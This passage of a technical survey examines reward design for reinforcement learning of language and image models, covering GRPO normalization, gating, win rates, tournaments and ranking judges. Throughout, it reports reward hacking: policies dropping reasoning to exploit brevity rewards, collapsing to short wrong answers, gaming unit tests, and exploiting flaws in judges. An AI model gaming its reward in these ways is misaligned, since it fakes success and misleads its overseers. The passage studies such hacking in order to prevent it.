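| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
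| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

Under the brevity reward, the policies learned to state a guess without any reasoning. MO-GRPO, which succeeded in translation, failed here because both rewards already used the same scale, and giving them equal influence still favored the easier one. A simplified version of Ba and colleagues' optimal-transport targets also collapsed. Reducing the auxiliary weight to 0.1 worked for negative answers with the 4-billion-parameter model, but only delayed the collapse with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

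Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), the proposed defense, has two stages:

1. It trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps. The reward whose copy moves least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token, becomes the anchor. The idea is that hacks are often answers the starting model would almost never write, so learning them requires a large move.
2. It discards the copies and trains the starting model on the reward anchor × (1 + λ · auxiliary) / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however brief it is, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct, brief answer earns 1.

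In the mathematics runs, the copies trained on an auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the method always selected correctness as the anchor. TAG also worked on programming tasks. When the auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, Qwen3-4B solved 58.5% of problems with TAG, compared with 10.8% with the summed rewards and 59.3% with correctness alone.

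The second stage produces most of the benefit, and a developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip the first. Liu and colleagues skipped it when they used GDPO and rewarded brevity only in correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

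The first stage is less certain because, as Li and colleagues note, a small move does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. A flawed reward would pass the test if the starting model already used the hack often. Gating also cannot help if the policy learns to exploit the anchor, for example by gaming the unit tests that define correctness.

### Phantom advantages in all-wrong groups

Normalization can cause a collapse even when the summed reward ranks answers sensibly. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studies a correctness reward with a length penalty:

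r = correct (1 or 0) − λ · min(length in characters / 512, 1)

With λ = 0.3, every correct answer scores at least 0.7 and every wrong answer scores 0 or less. The model in the main experiment solved about 71% of problems before training, so its average reward was at least 0.41. Giving up immediately would earn about 0, so trying earns clearly more on average.

In a group where every answer is wrong, however, only the length penalty distinguishes the answers. In Yu's example, the rewards range from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of up to about ±0.12, and dividing by the standard deviation raises them to about ±1.4. Yu calls these phantom advantages because they are as large as those in a group with both right and wrong answers but only favor shorter wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the resulting feedback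 loop, in which a length penalty on wrong answers reinforces itself.

A smaller penalty does not solve the problem, because standardization cancels λ like any other scale factor. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on agents that carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Task success fell to 1% or less when the coefficient on the extra reward was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Removing only the division by the standard deviation returned task success to the level of agents trained without the extra reward. The cancellation also helps explain why a weight of 0.1 was not reliably safe in Li and colleagues' experiments.

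DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, normally discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements. But the training software lets developers choose which score this filter checks. If it checks the penalized reward, the filter keeps an all-wrong group because its scores differ. Yu compared the options by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for 40 steps. The GRPO figures are averages of four runs, and the others come from single runs.

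| Groups excluded from the update | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy without the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Groups with equal penalized rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Groups that are all right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

The two failing GRPO setups ended with answers of roughly 3 to 18 tokens. Yu then repeated the comparison in an official DAPO implementation, changing only the score that the filter checked. When the filter checked the penalized reward, accuracy fell to 16.0%, and the software never needed to sample replacement groups. When it checked correctness, accuracy rose to 76.3%, and 29 of the 40 steps needed replacements.

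The danger depends on how often every answer in a group is wrong and on what the extra reward encourages. A 7-billion-parameter model produced almost no all-wrong groups on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell to zero on a harder mathematics set. In single runs, rewarding wrong answers for being longer or correctly formatted caused no collapse within 40 steps, probably because the policy could earn those rewards while still attempting the problem.

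Leaving out the standard deviation fixes this failure but not the one in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the summed reward itself favored the shortcut. Gating fixes both, because every wrong answer then scores 0 and the advantages in an all-wrong group are 0. MO-GRPO would not remove phantom advantages, because it standardizes the length scores in an all-wrong group to full size. GDPO can keep them small, because it applies the weights after normalizing within the group.

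Differences between wrong answers can still be useful if they measure progress. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to reinforcement learning, recommends partial credit on hard problems so that groups without a fully correct answer still provide a signal. But it warns that a policy can collect partial credit without getting closer to a solution. In one of its own runs, the reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

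## Win rates, rankings and tournaments within a group

GRPO rescales the scores that a reward model gives to a group of answers. Win rates, rankings and tournaments discard the scores and keep only which answers beat which others. Most of these methods also replace the reward model with a judge that evaluates several answers together. In experiments that separate the effects of the two changes, most of the measured gain comes from the new judge.

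### From verdicts to advantages

A win-rate method turns comparisons into a training signal in four steps:

1. The policy generates a group of G answers to a prompt.
2. A judge looks at each pair of answers and names the better one. A group has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so eight answers need 28 verdicts.
3. Each answer's reward is its win rate, the number of its wins divided by G − 1.
4. The algorithm standardizes the win rates within the group, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards.

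Win rates can be computed even when the verdicts are inconsistent. Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. Then A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3 and an advantage of +0.58, and D has a win rate of 0 and an advantage of −1.73. Pointwise scores couldn't produce this cycle, because they put the answers in a single order.

### Pref-GRPO

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues applied this method to FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, which generated eight pictures for each of 5,000 training prompts. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that reasons in writing before it picks the better of two pictures. For comparison, they trained the same generator with GRPO on pointwise scores from HPSv2 and from UnifiedReward, a related model that grades one picture at a time.

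Both pointwise rewards led to visible hacking. With HPSv2, images became oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, images more gradually became unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising. Adding CLIP scores to HPSv2's reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it. Images from Pref-GRPO kept the look of the original model.

The main outside measure was UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts, each with specific requirements. Gemini-2.5-Pro judges whether each picture meets each requirement. In a sample of 400 of these judgments, 83% matched the majority of five human raters. GenEval, a second benchmark, tests whether pictures contain what the prompt specifies.

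In another run, the researchers separated the effect of the reward's form from the effect of the judge. They took UnifiedReward's scores, counted how many of the other seven pictures each picture outscored, and trained on these win rates.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
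| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO beat pointwise training by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. Converting the scores into win rates contributed 0.70 of these points, or 12%, and the other 5.14 came from the new judge. The conversion accounted for 26% of the gain on GenEval and 19% on the aesthetic score. Some of the 0.70 points could be noise. The same untrained generator scores 61.30 in this comparison and 60.97 in another of the paper's tables, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

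Pref-GRPO raised scores most for writing text inside pictures, from 34.44 to 47.13, and for prompts that require logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. This suggests that its judge interprets the prompts better. Unlike UnifiedReward, UnifiedReward-Think reasons before deciding and is given two pictures together. Having it grade single pictures would have shown which advantage matters more.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the conversion the key to stable training, because it visibly reduced the drift toward dark pictures. Their evidence is a series of example pictures, since none of the measured scores reflects the darkening. Pointwise training on UnifiedReward raised every score in the table, and also those from PickScore and ImageReward, two models of human preference that were not used in training. Although this run maximized UnifiedReward's scores directly, it ended with a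 lower UnifiedReward score than the win-rate run, 3.14 against 3.20. The usual numerical sign of hacking, a higher proxy reward with lower quality, is therefore missing. A human comparison of the two sets of pictures would have been the natural test.

### What the conversion changes

Wang and colleagues argue that pointwise training leads to reward hacking because standardization amplifies tiny gaps between scores. They say win rates avoid this because they spread out between 0 and 1. But the algorithm standardizes the win rates too, so the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in either case.

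If eight pictures score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and so on up to 3.07, their advantages rise in equal steps from −1.53 to +1.53. Their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, which give the same advantages. The update in the paper's derivation contains a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, but the gaps between the scores shrink along with σ and cancel this factor.

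Converting scores to win rates matters when the scores are unevenly spaced. An extreme score then loses much of its influence, and the runner-up is no longer discouraged, as in the earlier group of three honest answers and a hack. In a group of eight without ties, win rates limit the top picture's advantage to +1.53, while standardized scores allow almost +2.65.

The conversion preserves exact ties. If one picture scores 3.1 and the other seven score 3.0, the best picture gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 under both signals, because standardizing a group with only two distinct values gives the same result whatever the gap between them. A pairwise judge that has to pick a winner breaks such ties, at random if it detects no difference.

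The pairwise judge gives a separate verdict on each comparison, so independent mistakes partly cancel out in a picture's win rate, whereas an error in a picture's pointwise score affects all seven of its comparisons. Some of Pref-GRPO's gain may therefore come from using 28 judgments per group instead of the eight used in the pointwise runs. Averaging several pointwise scores per picture would control for this.

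To test robustness, the researchers flipped each verdict with a probability of 10% during training. UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12. Random flips turn an expected win rate w into 0.1 + 0.8w, which narrows the differences between pictures but keeps their order. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works with a judge that consistently prefers some flaw.

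The cap on extreme scores seems the most plausible reason for the reduced darkening. If the darkest pictures score far above the rest, win rates reduce the top picture's advantage. They still favor the darker picture in every comparison that UnifiedReward gets wrong, so the drift should slow but not stop.

Training can also combine win rates with an ordinary score. When Wang and colleagues added a CLIP reward to Pref-GRPO, the UniGenBench score rose to 70.02 and the GenEval score to 71.26, while the aesthetic score fell from 6.52 to 6.44. They saw no obvious hacking in this run.

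### Tournaments for agents

Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation when each answer is a long record of an agent's work. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips or write research reports using search and other tools. Each record, called a trajectory, contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues object to pointwise scores because they are noisy. As the agent improves, its trajectories become similar, and a judge gives nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale up to 1. When a judge scored the same trajectories repeatedly, one trajectory's scores varied about as much as the scores of different trajectories. The spread within a group includes this noise, so if the noise has 90% of the group's standard deviation, real differences account for only 19% of the variance. However, the demonstration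 uses a single example query, and the researchers don't repeat it with a pairwise judge. The argument is also better at explaining why training stalls than why it goes wrong, since purely random errors favor no particular hack.

ArenaRL's judge reads two trajectories together and scores both, with attention to the reasoning and the tool calls as well as the final answer. It does this in both orders, and the algorithm adds up the scores so that neither position has an advantage. A tournament then ranks the group:

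1. The agent produces one trajectory by always choosing the likeliest next token. This is the anchor. It samples the other N − 1 trajectories at random, which makes them more varied.
2. The judge compares every other trajectory with the anchor. The resulting scores determine the seeding, a provisional ranking of the whole group.
3. In the first round of a knockout tournament, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second-to-last, and so on. Winners advance and losers drop out.
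4. A trajectory's final rank depends on how far it got. Average scores from earlier matches decide the order among those that lost in the same round.
5. With the best rank counted as 0, the reward is 1 − rank/(N − 1). The algorithm then standardizes the rewards.

The seeding keeps strong trajectories apart in the first round. With random pairings in a group of eight, the two best would meet in that round one time in seven. The loser would then rank fifth at best, with a reward of 0.43 and a negative advantage, while the reward for second place is 0.86.

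Seeding and knockout rounds together take 2N − 2 comparisons for a group of N. A group of eight needs 14 and a group of 16 needs 30, compared with 28 and 120 for all pairs. The researchers tried five formats on Open-Travel, their benchmark of 250 travel requests. The score is the share of comparisons the agent wins against trajectories from strong commercial models, excluding ties.

| Format, with groups of eight | Comparisons | Average win rate |
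|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random pairings | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

All the formats clearly improved on the starting model. The differences among the best three are small for a test of this size, where sampling error alone is about 3 points. A tournament thus produces nearly the same ranking with less computation. A trajectory that fools the judge still wins its matches in a tournament and takes first place.

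In the main experiments, which used groups of 16, ArenaRL reached 41.8% on Open-Travel, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at the starting model's 16.4%. On a benchmark of research tasks, ArenaRL reached 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%, counting only runs that produced a valid answer. ArenaRL produced valid answers in 99% of runs and GRPO in 17%, down from the starting model's 32%. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.30 and GRPO 73.60.

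These comparisons favor ArenaRL in two ways. First, its judge read the whole trajectory during training, while the GRPO judge read only the final answer, and the evaluation covered both the trajectory and the answer. Second, Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators, alongside Claude-4-Sonnet. Overall, the evaluators' verdicts agreed with human verdicts 73.9% of the time.

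Results from the smallest groups suggest that the judge matters more than the ranking. With two trajectories per group, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the rewards are scores or ranks. ArenaRL still reached 20.8% on Open-Travel with groups of two, more than GRPO did with groups of 16.

A follow-up, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), extended the tournament so that the judge also identifies the steps that decided a match. In trajectories with a positive advantage, those steps get up to twice the trajectory's advantage. The judge also extracts reusable advice, which the system stores and adds to later prompts. The table shows the paper's comparison of the methods, which is better matched because they all use the same 8-billion-parameter model and judge. BRPO, from *Writing-Zero*, compares each answer with a random member of the group.

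| Method | What the judge reads | Travel | Research (valid answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One final answer | 16.4% | 25.2% (17%) |
| BRPO | Two final answers | 25.8% | 40.1% (88%) |
| Pref-GRPO | Two final answers | 32.2% | 47.3% (96%) |
| ArenaRL | Two whole trajectories | 35.9% | 54.7% (99%) |
| ArenaFlow | Two whole trajectories | 55.4% | 69.1% (99%) |

GRPO, BRPO and Pref-GRPO all began with the same supervised training, and their judge saw only final answers. Pref-GRPO's lead over GRPO therefore comes from letting the judge see two answers together, from the larger number of verdicts, or from the win rates themselves, rather than from inspecting the reasoning. ArenaRL and ArenaFlow skipped the supervised stage here, which may explain why ArenaRL scored lower than in its own paper. Most of ArenaFlow's further gain comes from the stored advice, without which the travel score fell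 from 55.4% to 41.2%.

These experiments show that agents learn more from comparisons. None of them tracks the training reward against an independent measure until hacking appears, so they don't show how long the reward signal stays trustworthy.

### A reward model that outputs rankings

A model can also rank several answers in one pass. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, trained a reward model that reads four answers together and outputs their order. Its training data put every correct answer above every incorrect one. A conventional reward model's scores decided the order among equally correct answers, unless those scores placed an incorrect answer above a correct one, in which case a stronger language model supplied the order.

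Their training method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), splits a group of eight answers into two sets of four and ranks each set. It then merges the rankings by sorting first by correctness, then by rough length with shorter correct answers first, and finally by the model's ranking. If correctness cannot be checked, the reward depends only on rank, as in ArenaRL. If it can, rank adds a small bonus:

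reward = correct (1 or 0) + 0.1 · tanh(lowest rank / rank − 1)

In a group of eight, the bonus is 0.1 for the best answer, 0.076 for the fourth and 0 for the last. Because the bonus never exceeds 0.1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. The bonus is meant to let the model learn from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which ordinary GRPO cannot use. In one of the researchers' GRPO runs, the share of usable groups fell below 40% late in training.

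Ranking can penalize correct answers. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the lower-ranked ones still fall below the group's average, and training would make them rarer. With rewards based on rank alone, the same happens to any correct answer in the lower half of a group. RLRR therefore limits the advantages to at least −0.001 for correct answers and at most +0.001 for incorrect ones. With standardized ranks, eight correct answers would have advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. After the limits apply, the top four keep +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the other four get −0.001.

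With RLRR, the advantages no longer sum to zero. Training now pushes the policy toward its answers when the group is correct and away from them when the group is wrong. This restores some of the absolute information that subtracting the group mean removed.

A control experiment suggests that much of the ranking model's benefit may not depend on judging quality beyond correctness. The researchers kept correct answers above incorrect ones but put equally correct answers in random order. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model, so the random order achieved 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain. With groups of 16, where fewer groups are all correct or all incorrect, GRPO matched the ranking model at an average of 55.4% on a broader set of benchmarks. Replacing the group mean with a fixed baseline, a more direct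 way to use absolute correctness, made results worse and training less stable.

Writing tasks have no correctness check, so they test the ranking itself. Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 70.90 on WritingBench before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Trained on scores | Trained on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 72.88 | 73.64 |
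| URM, 8 billion parameters | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking model | – | 81.33 |

The pattern resembles that of Pref-GRPO. Converting existing scores into ranks added 0.76 and 1.59 points, and using the model that is given several answers together added at least 6.6 more. Surprisingly, this model provides a much better training signal than conventional reward models, even though it was trained partly on scores from such a model. The only evaluator was WritingBench's scoring model, which had rated the largely unreadable baseline in *Writing-Zero* above BRPO. Without a second judge or human readers, it is unclear how much of the jump to 81.33 reflects better writing.

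### How accurately judges score, compare and rank

If the judge is the main source of improvement, it makes sense to measure judges directly. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) did so using a simulated lunar lander, whose program provides an exact score to check judgments against. Two language models read 2,046 short descriptions of how a flight continued. They scored each description from 0 to 10, compared two of them, or ranked a whole set. The table shows how often they ordered a pair correctly, counting ties as half correct.

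| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Both judges were 7 to 10 points more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them, and the gap was wider for the stronger model. Ranking a set of descriptions was almost as accurate as comparing two at a time.

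Much of the difference comes from ties. Flash gave a score of 9 to 731 descriptions and 0 to 274, so half of the pairs had equal scores. Among pairs with different scores, accuracy works out to about 63% for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, not far below the rankings. A finer scale might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, although pairs with different scores are presumably easier to judge. Every format was close to chance when two flights were almost equally good, but comparisons were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than scores when the flights clearly differed.

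The absolute figures understate how well the judges did, because the program's score includes details the instructions left out. For example, the program gives no landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly, even if the lander is standing still on both legs.

Yu also shows which errors in comparisons do little harm. If a judge sometimes picks the first answer regardless of content, and the order of presentation is unrelated to the answers, this bias favors good and bad answers equally often. It adds noise but does not change the direction of the average update. In one test, the lander's final score was 262 without errors. With artificial errors in about a quarter of the verdicts, the score was 250 when the errors came from position bias and 258 when they were concentrated on close calls, but 70 when they affected clear-cut cases at the same rate as close calls. A preference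 for a feature such as length would be a different kind of error, because it favors the same answer in either position.

A judge can also do well in a test and fail in training. Yu added a requirement that the lander come down on the left half of the pad, and Flash-Lite picked the correct landing in 98% of test pairs. In the first training runs, every flight crashed. Early in training, almost all the flights the judge compared were crashes, and the descriptions left out the speeds it needed to tell a near-landing from a violent impact. With better descriptions, 99% of the flights that did not crash ended on the left, but only 27% of all flights landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons were exact. The judge still did no better than chance on pairs of similar crashes.

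In another of Yu's experiments, fresh comparisons from a reliable source protected against reward hacking, but a network trained on such comparisons did not. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, Yu trained a network on exact comparisons and let its predictions replace the comparisons in the advantage. The policy at first improved faster than any other, but after about 1.2 million steps it steadily got worse, while the network's accuracy on pairs of states stayed at about 67%. The policy's final score was 798, compared with 2,196 when the advantage kept the observed comparisons and used a learned network only to reduce noise. According to Yu, the policy had found errors in how the network valued actions, which the accuracy test did not measure.

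When outcomes are uncertain, counting wins can favor an action that is worse on average. Suppose a risky action gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise. It beats a safe action that always scores 0 in nine of ten comparisons, but loses 1.1 points on average. In a simulation of this kind, training on comparisons and training with GRPO both ended with the riskier choice in all 20 runs. Only training on rewards without standardization led to the safe choice every time.

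### The cost of comparing and the case for single scores

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, so doubling a group roughly quadruples the judge's work. Wang and colleagues measured the time that Pref-GRPO spends on rewards in one training step with four prompts:

| Pictures per prompt | Pointwise: requests | Pointwise: time | Pairwise: requests | Pairwise: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
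| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 12 | – | – | 264 | 14 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

At 16 pictures, the pairwise judge handled 7.5 times as many requests in 4.4 times the time, because a server can process many requests in parallel. The extra time is tolerable for images, which are already slow to generate. The request counts also show that the judge saw each pair in only one order. By Yu's argument, this does little harm as long as the order is arbitrary, and judging both orders would double the number of requests.

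Comparing long texts takes more compute. In *ArenaFlow*'s comparison on travel planning, Pref-GRPO needed 960 judgments for eight groups of 16, against 128 for GRPO. It also used 13 times as many tokens and took 2.1 times as long to train. ArenaRL's tournament needed 240 judgments and took 1.3 times as long to train as GRPO.

Ranking several answers in one pass takes even less compute. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps take 79.1 GPU-hours with their ranking model and 85.5 with a conventional reward model. But the judge has to read all the answers at once, which becomes impractical when each one is a long report.

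*Think Before You Score* instead uses comparisons to train its reward model for images. The model first writes a list of criteria for the prompt and picture, checks the picture against each one, and then gives a single score. Once trained, it evaluates each picture only once, however large the group is.

Pairs of pictures still help to train this scorer, but the usual Bradley–Terry objective keeps rewarding a larger gap between two scores even when their order is already right, so the scores drift toward the two ends of the scale. Niu and colleagues identify the same pressure in conventional reward models and respond by discarding the size of the scores. *Think Before You Score* instead changes the reward so that widening the gap beyond a set margin adds nothing. The model evaluates each picture in a pair eight times without seeing the other. An evaluation receives a reward of 1 if its score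 is on the correct side of the other picture's average by that margin, and 0 otherwise.

With about 4,000 pairs, this step raised the model's accuracy on two sets of human preferences, excluding ties, from 70.1% to 71.2% and from 65.8% to 67.9%. The model also kept giving different pictures different scores while it was used to train an image editor. After 300 steps, the standard deviation of its scores within a group had fallen by 14.9%, compared with 50.5% for EditScore, a reward model eight times the size. The finished editors were about equally good, so the wider spread brought no visible benefit in this test.

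Using the scorer from *Think Before You Score* as a training reward raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.73. Pref-GRPO raised the same generator's score from 62.92% to 70.53%. These similar gains suggest that a careful judge scoring single images can improve a generator about as much as one comparing pairs, though the comparison is rough because the training prompts and setups differed. *Think Before You Score* does not examine whether long training on its scores leads to hacking.

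## Rewards that depend on the other answers in the group

An answer's win rate depends on the other answers in its group, so it falls when a strong answer joins. Diversity bonuses, which reward an answer for differing from the others, also depend on the rest of the group, as do rewards that steer the policy toward a target mix of answers. With such rewards, each answer influences the rewards that make up its own baseline. Subtracting the group mean then makes training follow a different objective from the one the developer wrote down, even if every score is accurate.

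### The group mean as part of the objective

Suppose answer y is in a group with G − 1 other answers sampled at random from the policy. Let own(y) be the average reward y receives, and others(y) the average total reward of the other answers when y is present. If the goal is to maximize the group's average reward, y should get credit for own(y) + others(y). GRPO without division by the standard deviation instead subtracts the average reward of the other answers from y's reward, then multiplies by the constant 1 − 1/G. Apart from that constant, y's average credit is own(y) − others(y)/(G − 1).

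Gao and colleagues combine these cases in one formula. Up to a positive constant, the expected update is the average over answers of

(own(y) + α · others(y)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The true gradient of the group's average reward has α = +1, training without a group baseline has α = 0, and GRPO has α = −1/(G − 1). With an ordinary reward, others(y) is the same for every y, so it cancels and α has no effect. With a group-dependent reward, GRPO penalizes an answer for raising its groupmates' rewards and favors it for lowering them.

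This is equivalent to a game where each answer's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of its groupmates. The payoffs sum to zero, which is why the paper's title compares GRPO to a tournament. Larger groups move α toward 0, not toward +1. A developer might reasonably want α = 0, which credits each answer only with its own reward, but a negative α is hard to justify.

### Win rates as a game

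The win rates in a group always add up to G/2, so others(y) equals G/2 − own(y). Because own(y) + others(y) is constant, its true gradient is zero and the training curve cannot show progress.

GRPO still learns from win rates because its negative α gives own(y) a weight of G/(G − 1), so answers that usually beat the policy's other answers become more likely. If the win rate is the sole reward, the extra weight changes only the step size. If a developer adds an ordinary score, the win rate counts for 2 times as much as intended in groups of two and 1.14 times as much in groups of eight. Setting α to +1 would remove the win-rate signal.

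A badly designed group can also remove the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) considers a symmetric game in which one output is scored as both players. If both scores enter the same group, the output's two advantages cancel exactly.

The idea of training on comparisons as a game predates GRPO's use of win rates. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, a pairwise judge that outputs a probability of winning. They then look for the policy

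π* = arg max over π of (min over π′ of P(π beats π′))

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats π* more than half the time. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding it does not require training two competing policies. In the paper's method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, each sample's reward is its win rate against other samples from the same policy. With a suitable learning algorithm, the average of the policies produced during training approaches an equilibrium.

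### Cyclic preferences

The game formulation matters most when no scalar score can represent the preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

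*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. If at least three people rank the answers partly at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Because this second result assumes partly random rankings, it does not establish how common cycles are among real answers.

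Language-model judges produce cycles, but rarely. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for random verdicts. A third to a half of the documents still had at least one cycle, because eight summaries form 56 triples. Ranking methods designed to repair cycles did not consistently agree better with human rankings than plain win rates did, so the cycles look mostly like noise. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more inconsistency when the compared models were closer in quality, and answers within a training group are usually close in quality. Neither study rules out cycles that arise from combining different people's preferences.

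In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with three simulated populations, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option. The tests used simple choices and simulated robots rather than language models. When the researchers flipped verdicts at random, self-play did worse than the reward model on some tasks, because a learned model averages out some of the noise.

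Cycles can also keep training from settling. A policy that mostly answers B shifts toward A, then toward C, then back to B. The average policy can approach the equilibrium while the current one keeps circling it. To prevent this, Munos and colleagues compare the policy with a blend of itself and the starting model. For an idealized version of this method, Nash-MD, they prove that the current policy converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty.

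They also trained summarization policies against different opponents, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table gives each policy's win rate against a baseline trained with a reward model.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Fixed starting model | 14.8% |
| The current policy itself | 48.9% |
| Blend with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model | 59.8% |

The fixed opponent probably became too easy to beat, since even the policy trained against it beat the starting model 94.3% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with the baseline is not entirely fair because the two approaches use different learned models. Comparisons among the three opponents are more direct because all three share a preference model and training settings.

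Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly might avoid reward hacking, but the preferences define the equilibrium, so their flaws can carry over to it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is a single answer if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. If a hack wins most of its comparisons against every other answer, the equilibrium would therefore consist entirely of the hack. Most theoretical analyses assume that the preferences are fixed and known, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, so they do not address a learned judge's mistakes.

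Developers therefore need an outside measure of progress. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tracking a language model on held-out prompts with Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses against other models. With the first training recipe, the rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, but with the final recipe it rose throughout. The ratings predicted that the finished model would beat GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.

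### Diversity bonuses

GRPO's negative α does more damage to a diversity bonus. Suppose an answer's reward is its quality plus λ times its average distance from its groupmates, and let D(y) be the average distance between y and a random answer. The bonus adds λ · D(y) to own(y). It adds the same amount to others(y), because each of the G − 1 groupmates gets 1/(G − 1) of its bonus from its distance to y. The true gradient therefore gives D(y) a weight of 2λ, while GRPO gives it λ · (G − 2)/(G − 1). The fraction that GRPO retains is

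(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

This is 0 in groups of two, 1/3 in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. In a group of two, each answer is the same distance from the other, so both get the same bonus. GRPO removes that bonus when it subtracts the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation does not restore it.

Gao and colleagues tested the formula on the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The model chose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The bonus was the share of groupmates that chose a different option, with λ = 1. The table shows how often the trained policies chose each option. Team-GRPO, the researchers' corrected method, uses α = +1.

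| Training | Bonus retained | Quality 1 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of four | 1/3 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 3/7 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| No group baseline, groups of two | 1/2 | 75.8% | 24.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | All | 54.1% | 28.5% | 13.6% | 3.8% |

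The theory predicted these percentages to within about one percentage point. It also predicts when a larger λ can compensate. Tripling λ in groups of four gave nearly the same policy as Team-GRPO, but no value of λ works in groups of two.

A larger λ is not enough if the reward multiplies quality by diversity, as in a published method called DARLING. In a group of two with qualities q₁ and q₂ and distance d, the first answer's advantage is then

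½ · (q₁ − q₂) · (1 + λd)

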